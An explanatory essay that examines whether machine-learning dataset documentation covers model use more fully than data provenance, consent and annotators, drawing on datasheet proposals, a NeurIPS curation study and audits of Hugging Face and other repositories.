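# Why dataset documentation says more about model use than about where the data came from

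## What dataset documentation is meant to record

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that people use to train or test a computer model. The examples may be photographs, sentences, voice recordings or rows of hospital records. Many come with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as the name of the person in a photograph or the words spoken in a recording. Dataset documentation is any text or metadata that the publisher supplies to describe the collection, such as a research paper, a web page, a completed form or a text file included with the data. It usually covers the dataset's purpose and file organisation more fully than where the data came from, who collected and labelled it, and whether the people in it consented. To judge that difference, readers need some idea of what documentation should contain and whom it is for.

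Several people make a dataset, and they may never meet. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish between speakers, annotators and curators. Speakers produce the words, annotators add labels or transcripts, and curators choose what to include, for instance by selecting search terms or interviewees. A speaker is a data subject, a person whose words, image, voice or records are in the dataset. An annotator is a data worker, often paid by the task.

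The people who train models on a dataset often don't know the people who made it. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, interviewed 13 practitioners who work with voice or similar data. They describe some who build datasets to a specification, some who buy them, and others, whom they call scavengers, who look for free ones because vendors charge tens of thousands of dollars. Academic researchers also reuse datasets as benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing algorithms. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, compare such datasets to infrastructure like data centres and networks, which people rely on but overlook until something breaks.

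A reuser has the files and whatever the makers wrote down. Anyone can count the recordings and measure their length, but the files don't show why the curator left some recordings out or what the speakers signed. A reuser can also go a long time without noticing facts that are audible in the data. One practitioner told Reid and Williams about working with a popular speech dataset and feeling familiar with it, then finally listening to the clips and noticing that every voice was North American, which the paper introducing the dataset had stated explicitly.

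### The questions in a datasheet

The datasheet is the best-known attempt to standardize what dataset creators should record. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group when they reach that stage.

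The first group, motivation, covers the dataset's purpose, creators and funders. Composition is the longest group. In it, creators state what a single example consists of, how many examples there are, what labels and errors they contain, and whether they are a representative sample of something larger. They also describe any recommended split of the data into training and test sets. If the data are about people, creators add which subgroups appear, whether a reader could identify anyone, and whether the data reveal sensitive information such as health or religion.

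Most questions about how the makers treated people fall under the collection process. They cover who gathered the data, over what period and for what pay, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work. They also cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, the exact wording of that consent, and whether they could later withdraw it. The questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling cover what the creators did to the raw data before publishing it, and whether the raw version survives. Under uses, creators list past tasks, other possible ones, and tasks for which nobody should use the data. Distribution covers licences and third-party restrictions. Maintenance covers who hosts the dataset, how to reach them, whether they correct errors, and how long they may keep data about people.

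Gebru and colleagues tried early drafts of the datasheet on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers removed the section and moved its questions to the stages they concerned. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They name dataset creators and dataset consumers as the two main groups of intended readers, and add that the individuals in the data, policy makers and consumer advocates may also find a datasheet valuable.

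Other proposals add to this. Data statements, Bender and Friedman's form for language data, add a profile of speakers and annotators (age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social position). If a dataset is made from earlier ones, an appendix includes their data statements. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a format developed with teams at Google. It adds layers of detail on 31 themes, so a reader can stop at a short overview or go on to the reasons behind a decision. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) adds statistics that software can compute from the data. Only basic metadata is compulsory in that label, and a module on privacy and consent was an idea for later versions. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) adds warnings tied to the particular use a reader selects.

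Writing a datasheet for each dataset is now standard advice. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations of the datasheet proposal, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registry. Neither the citation count nor the recommendation shows how many dataset creators fill one in.

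Archives start documenting earlier than any of these forms, before they acquire the material. Jo and Gebru (2019) interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in California and describe their procedure in *Lessons from Archives*. A mission statement sets the topics, and a collection policy based on it defines what staff look for and what they refuse. Staff then appraise each possible acquisition for its fit with the mission, its rarity, its value to future readers and the authenticity of its provenance, which is the recorded origin of the material and the chain of copies and changes since. They may still discard single items later, for example on privacy grounds. Archivists record these decisions as well as a description of the holdings, so later readers can learn how the collection was formed.

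Jo and Gebru found nothing like these layers of review in machine learning, where collection often begins with whatever is already online. They concede that such review takes time and money. They also concede that archives aim to preserve heritage, while many datasets exist to raise a model's accuracy score. Hutchinson and colleagues propose borrowing some of the same discipline from software engineering, with five documents for each dataset. The first document begins with the question of whether anyone needs the data.

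### Two kinds of information

The items on all these forms fall roughly into two kinds. Model-facing information, such as tasks, format, size, splits and benchmark results, helps someone train or test a model on the data. Sourcing information covers where the data came from, how and by whom it was collected and labelled, and on what terms. In a datasheet, many of the composition and uses questions are model-facing, and most of the collection questions are about sourcing. Lee (2022), in *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage*, notes that the same document can serve different readers, as a compliance checklist for its makers, a practical guide for people training models, a teaching aid for the public, and a means of recourse for those whose data it describes.

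Some items, such as the labelling procedure, belong to both kinds. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) adds datasheet questions for speech, written after a review of 178 studies and 220 datasets. It cites a finding that more than 15% of speech-recognition errors come from faulty transcripts, often made by transcribers who did not speak the dialect fluently. A model builder wants to know who typed the transcripts because the transcribers' mistakes become the model's mistakes. A speaker of African American English, which transcribers systematically get wrong, wants to know because the wrong words are paired with recordings of her voice. Representativeness also belongs to both kinds, since it helps the builder predict where the model will fail and affects whether the product will recognise the speech of people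 like her.

The division between sourcing and model-facing information sorts questions by who needs the answer; it does not reflect two kinds of data. Bender and Friedman observed in 2018 that papers on new language datasets typically discussed the annotation process carefully but very rarely described the speakers or annotators in any detail. A researcher who counts annotation as sourcing will therefore find a narrower gap in the same papers than one who counts it as model-facing information.

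### An example: 10,000 voice clips

Suppose a university group publishes 10,000 voice clips. The dataset is invented, but the entries follow the forms above. A model builder needs something like this:

> This dataset contains 10,000 clips of spoken English from 412 speakers, 15 hours in total, for the task of turning speech into text. Each clip is a single-channel WAV file at 16,000 samples a second and has one transcript. We use 8,000 clips for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing, with no speaker in more than one split. Our baseline model gets 9% of the test words wrong.

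With these lines she can train a model the same afternoon and compare her score with the baseline, but she cannot learn whose voices these are, whether the speakers consented, whether their consent covers a commercial product, or who typed the transcripts. If her system later fails for Welsh callers, she cannot tell from the documentation whether the data included any Welsh speakers.

A recorded speaker, or an auditor checking the project from outside, needs different lines:

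> Between March and June 2023 a contractor recorded 6,000 clips from 250 adults in Leeds and Glasgow and paid each £15. They signed a form allowing the use of their voices in speech recognition research (full text attached). We took the other 4,000 clips, which feature 162 speakers, from public videos and did not contact the speakers. Five freelancers typed the transcripts for 8 pence a clip, and a second person checked one clip in ten. Speakers can ask us to delete their clips, but we cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

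Now the auditor can see that 162 people never gave consent (agreement to a stated use), and that a company cloning voices would go beyond what the other 250 signed. But he doesn't know the format, the splits or the error rate. If he suspects that the model does worse on the people from the videos, he needs to know which split holds their clips to test this, so he needs the builder's lines as well as his own. Both sets of lines also leave out the number of speakers with each accent, which both readers would want.

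Documentation for voice datasets tends to cover intended use more fully than the data's origins. Reid and Williams examined the documentation for nine voice datasets. All nine had a summary and eight stated the intended task. Eight gave the speakers' gender, but only two gave their accent, one their nationality and one their age. Consent was often unclear. LibriSpeech, a widely used English dataset, consists of audiobooks read by volunteers who had agreed to make audiobooks but not to be in a dataset. For TED-LIUM, made from recorded TED talks, Reid and Williams could not establish whether the speakers had consented. They chose the nine datasets for variety, so the proportions can't be generalized to all voice datasets.

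### Mentioned, detailed, true

A reviewer can check whether documentation includes an item, whether it gives enough detail to act on, and whether it is correct. It is easy to measure only the first and report the result as if it covered all three.

*NatCS* (2023), which introduces a set of customer-support conversations, has a heading for speaker demographics, but says under it only that men and women of various ages took part and that no detailed figures are available. *Did they answer?* (2021), a study of testimony to the US Congress, gives the age, gender, ethnicity and first language of the person who wrote the annotation guidelines, but for the annotators each of these entries reads "No information was collected". Bender and Friedman would still count such entries as useful, since an explicit statement that information is unavailable gives a fuller picture than silence. They are right,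 but a completeness score, which measures the share of expected items present, can count a statement that information is missing the same as a full answer.

A detailed data card can still be inaccurate. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams at Google copy a finished data card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. The copies contained "identical but inaccurate responses" and carried over errors from the original. Some teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of the answer.

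Gebru and colleagues' own sample datasheet shows that a completed answer isn't always informative or accurate. They compiled it from published sources to describe Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007. They answer "No" on consent and explain that the pictures were already public, which is brief but gives readers something they can act on. They answer "Unknown" on whether the people were notified and whether there was an ethics review. The question about sensitive data lists racial origin and biometrics among its examples, but they reply that nothing is confidential because it all came from news stories, which answers a different question. The datasheet also gives the number of people as 5,749 in the text but 5,649 in a table.

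That last error is easy to correct. The same table lists 1,680 people with two or more photographs and 4,069 with one, for a total of 5,749, and anyone with the files could count the names. But if the documentation for the 10,000 clips wrongly recorded that all 412 speakers had signed the consent form, no measurement of the audio would reveal the mistake. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to prove even what a dataset contains. An auditor who wanted proof of consent would have to see the signed forms, so Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues include a question about whether such agreements are available alongside the datasheet.

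## The NeurIPS study behind the finding, and what "reliability" means in it

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), a University of Toronto study, scores dataset documentation from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, against standards from libraries and archives. It concludes that the conference prioritizes "model-work adjacent" documentation, the parts closest to building and testing models. Every paper in the final sample explained the dataset's purpose, and none estimated the environmental impact of making it. But 93% of the evaluations also found at least a basic account of how the creators collected the data, and the study has no separate score for consent. The study is good evidence that documentation is often thin, but weaker evidence that it favours model use over the data's origins.

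NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, partly because researchers were using datasets as benchmarks for purposes their creators never intended. The track accepted 174 papers that year and 322 in 2023. Its review form includes a question on whether a paper gives enough detail on collection, maintenance and ethical use, so its authors probably document their datasets better than most. For example, *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 58% of 232 dataset papers from the track discussed social concerns, compared with 12% of those in scientific data journals.

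### Eighteen elements and two standards

Data curation means managing data throughout its life so that others can find, trust and reuse it. Bhardwaj and her co-authors turned its principles into a scoring rubric, which they first tried out in an earlier paper, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024). The final version has 18 elements in five categories.

| Category | Elements |
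|---|---|
| Scope | Context, purpose and motivation; requirements (how the creators turned a real-world problem into a machine-learning one) |
| Ethicality and reflexivity | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint |
| Data pipeline | Data collection; data processing; data annotation |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; structured documentation (a datasheet or similar form) |
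| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability |

Reviewers read the paper, its appendices, the repository page and any datasheet. They mark each element as pass or fail against a minimum standard. They also rate each element that passes as full, partial or none against a standard of excellence.

The minimum is deliberately easy to meet, because any discussion of the element earns a pass. Reviewers do not judge whether the discussion is correct or the dataset is good, so a dataset passes on representativeness even if its authors admit that the sample is unrepresentative. Excellence is much harder to achieve, because "full" requires satisfying every part of the criterion.

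The table below paraphrases the earlier paper's criteria that matter most for sourcing and model-facing information. The researchers revised the rubric between rounds, so the final wording may differ slightly.

| Element | Minimum standard | Standard of excellence |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | How and why the creators gathered the data | How they chose their sources, by what criteria, and how they checked them |
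| Data annotation | How the creators arrived at the labels | How they settled disagreements, and how the labels reflect different worldviews |
| Ethicality | Why the benefits outweigh the harms, and informed consent if the data is about people | Discussion beyond what ethics checklists require, such as methods the creators rejected as harmful |
| Suitability | Why the dataset fits its stated purpose | How qualities such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness contribute to that fit |
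| Authenticity | How the creators verified the data's origin, and how processing affected it | How later users will be able to show that their copy is authentic |
| Reliability | How the creators checked that the data represents what it claims to | How the data will remain reliable when others reuse it |
| Reusability | Where the data came from, who collected it and when | Use of the field's own standards, a licence and further provenance |

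### How 60 evaluations become a pass rate

The researchers practised on 30 datasets over five rounds, with three reviewers for each dataset. Reviewers disagreed on 32% of scores in the training round and 7% three rounds later. Part of that improvement probably came from a new step in which reviewers read each other's scores, discussed the differences and could change their own. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they cannot tell how much came from a better rubric and how much from practice.

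The final round used 30 new datasets, drawn at random from the track's dataset papers and split evenly across 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two of the four reviewers scored each dataset, again with a chance to discuss disagreements. Their median agreement was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. Trained reviewers can evidently apply the rubric consistently, though they could do so even if it were a poor measure.

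The study covers 60 datasets in all, but its pass rates come only from the final 30. With two evaluations of each, every element has 60 scores:

> pass rate for an element = number of passes ÷ 60

A rate of 100% means 60 passes, while 93% means 56 passes and four fails. The fails could come from two datasets that both reviewers failed, or from as many as four on which they disagreed.

The sample size is 30, because having two people score the same paper doesn't add another paper. Even when all 30 datasets pass, as many as one in ten of the track's datasets could plausibly fail. Two elements with pass rates of 100% and 93% are too close to rank.

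### The scores

At the minimum standard, purpose, suitability and reliability scored 100%. Data collection, processing and annotation scored 93%, while context awareness and environmental footprint scored 0%. Fourteen of the 18 elements had pass rates above 50%.

The best dataset passed on 86% of the 18 elements (15.5, averaged across its two reviewers), and the worst passed on 39% (7). No dataset passed on context awareness or environmental footprint, so the best one missed only half an element beyond those two.

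Scores were much lower at the standard of excellence. The highest-scoring dataset earned "full" on half the elements, and two datasets earned it on none. Only one of the 18 elements received "full" in more than half of its evaluations. On ethicality, fewer than 20% of papers received either "full" or "partial". Bhardwaj and colleagues found that even papers that discussed informed consent tended to go only as far as ethics checklists required.

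The zero for context awareness partly reflects a strict criterion. To pass, a paper needed a positionality statement, in which the authors describe how their background and outlook may have shaped the work. This is the entire minimum standard on the poster that Bhardwaj and colleagues presented at the conference. The version in the earlier paper also accepted similar reflection in other forms. Under that version, American Stories, a dataset of text from historical US newspapers, passed without a positionality statement because its datasheet included a warning that the articles reflect their writers' biases. Some of the final 30 datasets might also have passed under the earlier version.

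### Three years without improvement

The median dataset passed 78% of the 18 elements in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The median share of "full" scores fell from 29% to 25% and then 13%. Over the same period the pass rate for structured documentation dropped from 80% to 50%.

NeurIPS added requirements during these years. In 2021 it required authors to submit documentation, a web address for the data, and details of licensing, hosting and maintenance. Later calls for papers added metadata, long-term preservation and persistent identifiers, which are references that still work if the data moves. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) notes that the conference only encouraged authors to use standard forms such as datasheets.

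With about ten datasets a year, though, the fall from 80% to 50% amounts to roughly three datasets. Even if authors' habits had not changed, two random groups of ten would differ by that much about one time in four. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement, and the sample doesn't support anything stronger. The sample also predates much of the track's growth. Submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). NeurIPS now requires machine-readable metadata with a few fields on responsible AI.

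### Reliability as a false friend

The perfect score for reliability is easy to misread because archivists use the word differently. In computing, a reliable system performs consistently, and people often call a dataset reliable if it is accurate and consistent. Archivists call a record reliable if it is "capable of standing for the facts to which it attests".

The researchers' guidance for reviewers illustrates the difference with a passport. A government could issue a genuine passport to a person who does not exist. It would be authentic, because it is what it purports to be, but not reliable, because there is no such citizen. Similarly, if a transcript in the invented set of 10,000 voice clips contains words the speaker never said, it is unreliable in the archival sense, even if a model trained on the clips gets the same score every time.

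Bhardwaj and colleagues call such terms false friends, like words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning. "Reliability" confused their own reviewers. In an early round, three of them scored the same dataset for reliability at the standard of excellence, and each gave a different answer. One chose "full", citing the dataset's persistent identifier and maintenance plan. Another chose "partial", citing the datasheet's maintenance section. The third chose "none" because the documentation did not discuss reliability when others reuse the data.

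The researchers sided with "none". A maintenance plan can keep a dataset online, but it does not ensure that its contents still represent the facts after someone has filtered or relabelled them. The researchers later added guidance on interpreting "reliability". Other studies use the term differently. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, includes quality control, maintenance and descriptive statistics under reliability, so its reliability scores would not be comparable with those in the NeurIPS study.

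### Is the well-documented part really about models?

Bhardwaj and colleagues give suitability and reliability as examples of elements close to model work. This is plausible for suitability, because one obvious way to show that a dataset suits its purpose is to train models on it and report the results. In a sample evaluation from an earlier round, FS-Mol, a dataset of molecules for drug discovery research, passed on suitability for this reason.

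The claim needs more argument for reliability, because whether a label or a recording represents the facts depends on how the data relates to the world, which need not involve a model. FS-Mol offers some support for the researchers' reading, since it also passed the reliability criterion based on its paper's benchmarking procedures, which clearly concern models. But that evaluation came before the extra guidance.

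The study's example from the final results, however, involves sourcing information. Papers tended to pass on reliability by describing what the data represented, such as the videos from which the creators had made screen captures. They then missed the standard of excellence because nobody else could obtain the videos to check. The 100% for reliability could therefore reflect good accounts of how researchers tested the data, of what they made it from, or a mix of the two.

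Data collection fits the "model-work adjacent" reading less well. The researchers include it among the areas that dataset creators prioritize, and they note that authors normally have to report these areas to get published. But how the data was gathered is information about sourcing, and at the minimum standard, papers described it about as often as they explained the dataset's purpose. The habit of describing one's methods would explain these scores at least as well as a preference for model work.

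Documentation often lacked more detailed information about collection. American Stories explained in detail how its creators obtained and processed newspaper scans, but the reviewer could not find why they had chosen the Library of Congress collection over other sources, and it received "partial" at the standard of excellence. This shortfall was not specific to sourcing, since nearly every element lacked detail. Only one element earned "full" more than half the time, so at least two of the three with perfect minimum scores did not.

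The two elements at 0% don't settle the question either. Environmental footprint is about the energy used and emissions produced in making a dataset, which isn't sourcing information as defined here. Context awareness covers only a small part of sourcing, the outlook of the people who made the dataset, and not where they got the data or on what terms. The contrast between 100% for purpose and 0% for these two elements shows that authors omit some things curators want, but not that they omit the data's origins.

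The rubric also has no separate elements for dataset size, training and test splits, or baseline results, which are the first things a model builder would look for. To test directly whether documentation says more about model use than about where the data came from, someone would have to score those items and the sourcing items separately, in the same documents and at the same level of detail.

### Where consent and provenance went

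Consent is part of the ethicality element. The minimum standard for that element also covers the balance of benefits and harms, and its consent requirement applies only to data about people. FS-Mol passed the ethicality element without discussing consent because its data is about molecules. A pass rate for ethicality would therefore differ from the share of papers that mention consent, and even more from the share of datasets whose creators obtained it. The researchers did not break their results down by type of dataset, which might have separated molecular data from data on faces and voices.

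The figure of under 20% at the standard of excellence doesn't show how many papers meet the usual ethics requirements, because authors have to go beyond them to do well on that standard, for example by discussing a collection method they rejected because it might cause harm. A paper could include the full text of every consent form and still receive "none" on this standard.

Provenance falls mainly under authenticity and reusability, and both overlap with data collection. The same information can be scored differently under each, as it was for the FS-Mol dataset. Its creators took their data from ChEMBL, a public database of chemical compounds, and published the code they used to extract it. Because of that code, the dataset passed on both collection and authenticity. It failed on reusability because the data files and metadata did not appear to state where the data came from, who collected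 it or when. Someone who received only the files would probably need the paper and the code to learn the data's origin.

The scores contain even less information about data workers. Authors can meet the annotation criterion by describing how they produced the labels, without mentioning who the annotators were or what they earned. Bender and Friedman had noticed the same imbalance in papers on language datasets. For the 10,000 voice clips, it would probably be enough to write that freelancers typed the transcripts and a second person checked one in ten. A sentence explaining that the group downloaded public videos to get a wider range of voices would meet the collection criterion, whether or not anyone had contacted the 162 people in them.

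Bhardwaj and colleagues list ethicality and reusability among the six elements that most need work, and recommend that dataset creators record provenance to improve reusability. They also warn that documentation is an imperfect guide to what creators did. Some may have asked every participant for consent without recording it, while others may have filled in the documentation without much thought. The researchers suggest that someone would need to watch people make datasets to tell these cases apart.

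## What is recorded and what is missing across dataset collections

Documentation for popular datasets usually describes their contents and gives some account of where those came from. It much less often records when the data were collected, who did the work, or whether anyone consented. Researchers have counted how often these items appear on hosting platforms, at NeurIPS and in scientific journals. Their results differ widely, largely because they read different documents and set different standards for counting an item as documented. Most of the datasets they examined date from before 2025, so the counts describe past practice better than current practice.

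### One hundred popular datasets

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*. They took 25 of the most popular datasets from each of four repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. For each dataset, they checked the page where users download the files for 39 items, mostly adapted from datasheet questions. An item counted as present if the page included the information, whether or not it was correct. The work first appeared at a 2023 conference, and none of the OpenML or UCI datasets had changed since the start of 2021, so the results are dated.

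| Item on the page | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Description of the examples | 92% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| Recommended training and test splits | 31% | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
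| When they collected it | 19% | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| Who collected it, and for what pay | 8% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Consent (38 datasets about people) | 5% | 25% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Unsuitable uses | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the 100 pages listed tasks the dataset had already been used for, but only about half explained how the creators collected the data. Guidance for model builders was also incomplete. Fewer than a third of the pages recommended a way to split the data, and only two named a use to avoid.

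The 5% for consent represents two datasets, one on Hugging Face and one on OpenML. Hugging Face reaches 25% because only four of its 25 datasets were about people. One page in the sample mentioned an ethics review, and none discussed how the dataset might affect the people in it.

The repositories differ most on items that some sites build into every page. OpenML and UCI gave licence terms for all their datasets, while Hugging Face gave them for fewer than half. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the metadata each site displays. The share of datasets that described how creators collected the data varied less, from 36% at UCI to 64% on OpenML.

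The share of UCI pages with summary statistics is uncertain, because the text of the paper gives 100% and its table gives 0%. Every Kaggle and OpenML page had these statistics and no Hugging Face page did, so the overall figure of 50% fits the table. A figure of 100% at UCI would have raised it to 75%.

Rondina and colleagues read only the download pages, so they would have missed a consent procedure that the creators described only in a paper. A reuser who stops at the page would miss it too.

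### Why length and presence give different pictures

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed all 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. A dataset card is the page that describes a dataset on the site. Another 16,632 datasets had an empty card or none. Hugging Face suggests a card template with five sections and 17 subsections. The researchers used software to match each card's headings to the template and count the words under them. Their results are also historical, since they found that the number of datasets on the site was doubling every 18 weeks.

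In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the general description took up 36.2% of the text and the structure section, which covers fields, format and splits, took up 33.6%. "Considerations for using the data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, took up only 2.1%. Still, 86% of these cards had something in all five sections, and across the site creators filled in 14 of the 17 subsections more than half the time.

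Sections differ in length partly because some information needs more space. The structure section calls for a sample record and a list of every field, which can run to a page. A short passage may also be complete. For the invented set of 10,000 voice clips, a single sentence could state that 250 speakers signed a consent form and 162 did not. Counting filled sections has the opposite weakness, because one vague sentence counts as much as a full account.

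The percentages also refer to different groups of cards. Only 8% of all cards had a section on considerations for use. Creators who included one usually completed its subsections and wrote about 98 words. The completion rate of more than half for those subsections covers only the cards that had the section. Yang and colleagues write at one point that about 2% of cards contain it, apparently confusing the share of text with the share of cards.

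The template's section on dataset creation is a better measure of sourcing information than the 2.1% or the 8%, because a section on biases and limitations need not say where the data came from. The creation section is meant to cover the source data, the annotation process, the reasons for making the dataset and any sensitive personal information. It appeared in 15% of cards, while the description appeared in 46% and the structure in 34%. The difference was larger in a sample of GitHub repositories linked to dataset papers, where 57% of the description files had a section on experiments and 8% had one on creation.

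These figures support the pattern, with two reservations. The most common section, "additional information", appeared in 58% of cards and covers the curators and the licence, which are partly sourcing information. The software also recognised sections by their headings, so it would have missed a paragraph on data sources under an unrelated heading.

Five doctoral students rated 150 of the dataset cards on a scale from 0 to 5 and found them weak on both kinds of information. On average, they gave the descriptions 2.92, the accounts of preprocessing 1.21 and the guidance on using the data 1.14. A card that is mostly description and structure can still be little help to someone who wants to use the dataset.

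*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Kapitsaki, which compared 11,682 popular cards with the data-governance requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Only 3.47% of the cards described their source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. The 3.47% is lower than the 15% above, but the two are not directly comparable because a card can have a section on creation that leaves out the source.

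### Where the data came from

Research papers give the origin of data far more often than download pages do. The largest recent count is in *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). *CroissantMiner* tested whether software could fill in Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format for machine-learning datasets. The researchers collected 602 papers, mostly about frequently downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, and used a language model to extract 30 fields from each. At least three people checked every field for 102 of the papers, and no one checked the fields for the other 500.

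All 102 checked papers stated what the dataset was for and described both how the creators collected it and the raw source. Of the unchecked papers, 100% stated the uses and 99% described each of the two sourcing items. The gap between uses and sourcing appears in a more specific detail, the period of collection, which only 26% of the checked papers and 21% of the others gave. Some of this evidence is recent, as 26 of the 88 checked papers that the researchers used for testing dated from 2024 or 2025.

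The 53% that Rondina and colleagues found for collection is lower than the CroissantMiner result, probably more because of the type of document studied than the years. Papers normally include a methods section, which download pages may lack. Bhardwaj and colleagues also read papers, and their 93% for collection is much closer to the CroissantMiner result.

Creators of datasets for testing models are similarly willing to name their sources. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, audited the documentation of 16 resources (11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images) dating from 2018 to 2024. They scored each kind of information 0 if it was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it, and 2 if a reader could inspect it, for example in a metadata field or a written protocol.

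All 16 resources scored 2 for documenting their sources. All 16 also mentioned whom or what the test results were meant to apply to, but none scored 2 for that. This partly contradicts the pattern of documentation covering model use better than data origins, because these resources were more specific about where the questions came from than about the people and settings the scores should represent. Eleven scored 2 for documenting their scoring rules, which plainly concern model use.

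However, naming a source is much easier than letting someone trace an example back to it. Documentation could score 2 for identifying where the material came from by naming Wikipedia, Reddit or a set of examinations. Only five of the 16 resources scored 2 on a separate item for web addresses, language tags, country fields and similar metadata. Someone would need that kind of detail to find out whether a benchmark contained her own Reddit post.

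Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, examined this difficulty more closely. They read 238 papers from the same conference track as Bhardwaj and colleagues, including every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two researchers classified the papers by hand. Of the 238 papers, 136 (57%) used data from an existing source, usually a public one.

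The origin of such data was often hard to trace. Authors wrote that they had "collected" or "exported" it, which could mean that they had scraped a website, downloaded a finished file or used an official interface. They also left out how they or the original owner had selected and cleaned it. In 72 papers, authors gathered data directly from people or places, and they generally described the cameras, sensors or web forms in detail. Wu and colleagues don't report what percentage of datasets a reader could trace, so "often" is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

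Some hosting choices can make a dataset's origin harder to recover. Personal and laboratory websites were the most common choice (44 papers), followed by the research archive Zenodo (34), GitHub (33) and Google Drive (32). Cloud drives and personal sites have no built-in place for metadata or version history, so someone who downloads a folder from one may receive only the examples, with no record of what the authors changed or when.

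### Who collected and labelled it

Papers usually describe how annotators produced the labels, but much less often describe the annotators. Among the human-checked CroissantMiner papers, 93% described the labelling method, 34% named the platform the annotators worked on, and 43% gave some information about who they were. Among the unchecked papers, the corresponding figures were 85%, 34% and 30%.

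Even the 43% figure overstates how much is recorded, because it includes vague entries. For MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the accepted entry for annotator demographics was "Graduate and undergraduate students", with no country, age, language or pay. Similarly, nine of the 16 resources Nayeem and Rafiei examined mentioned something about annotators, but none provided it in a form that readers could inspect.

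Human annotators worked on the datasets in 91 of the 238 NeurIPS papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed. The papers typically identified them in broad terms, as crowdworkers (41 papers), experts (36) or the authors themselves (19), with some papers using more than one group. But 13 of the 41 papers with crowdworkers did not name the site that recruited them, so an outsider could not check their working conditions.

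*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) reports a much lower figure for the same conference. It found a profile of the annotation team in 2.2% of annotated datasets, or about five papers. That percentage may be too low, because the study's software detected an annotation process in 98% of the NeurIPS papers, whereas Wu and colleagues found human annotators in 38%. Some labels come from programs, and in a manual check the software also mistook other data handling for annotation. If the true share of papers with human annotators is nearer 38%, the same five papers would still be only about 6% of them.

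An audit of medical imaging datasets found even less information about individual annotations. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) examined four well-known public datasets, all released before 2025: LIDC-IDRI (chest scans), BraTS (brain scans), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (several types of scan). Each was scored on 22 items. The average score was 29%, with 8% for provenance and 25% for quality documentation.

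In that audit, "provenance" covers only five items: the annotator's identity, the annotator's credentials, the software used, the date of annotation and whether anyone reviewed the result. None concerns which hospital supplied an image or whether the patient agreed. The audit also gives more credit for information stored in a standard, machine-readable form, and only half a point for details that appear elsewhere, such as in an accompanying paper. LIDC-IDRI scored one out of five, although its creators had published their protocol for four radiologists.

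Muthu and Shalen work for a company and derived all 22 items from a standard they were proposing, so a dataset in their format scores 100% by design. The four existing datasets they scored lack records that this standard requires, but four are too few to establish how common the problem is. Scores were also low on model-facing items, averaging 38% for documentation of training and test splits and 27% for documentation of file structure.

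### Consent and licences

Few studies besides that of Rondina and colleagues have counted how often documentation covers consent. The Hugging Face template that Yang and colleagues studied and the 30 Croissant fields both include sensitive personal information but not consent, so a creator could fill in every field without saying whether the people in the data had consented. Among the CroissantMiner papers, only 30% of those checked and 26% of the others covered sensitive information.

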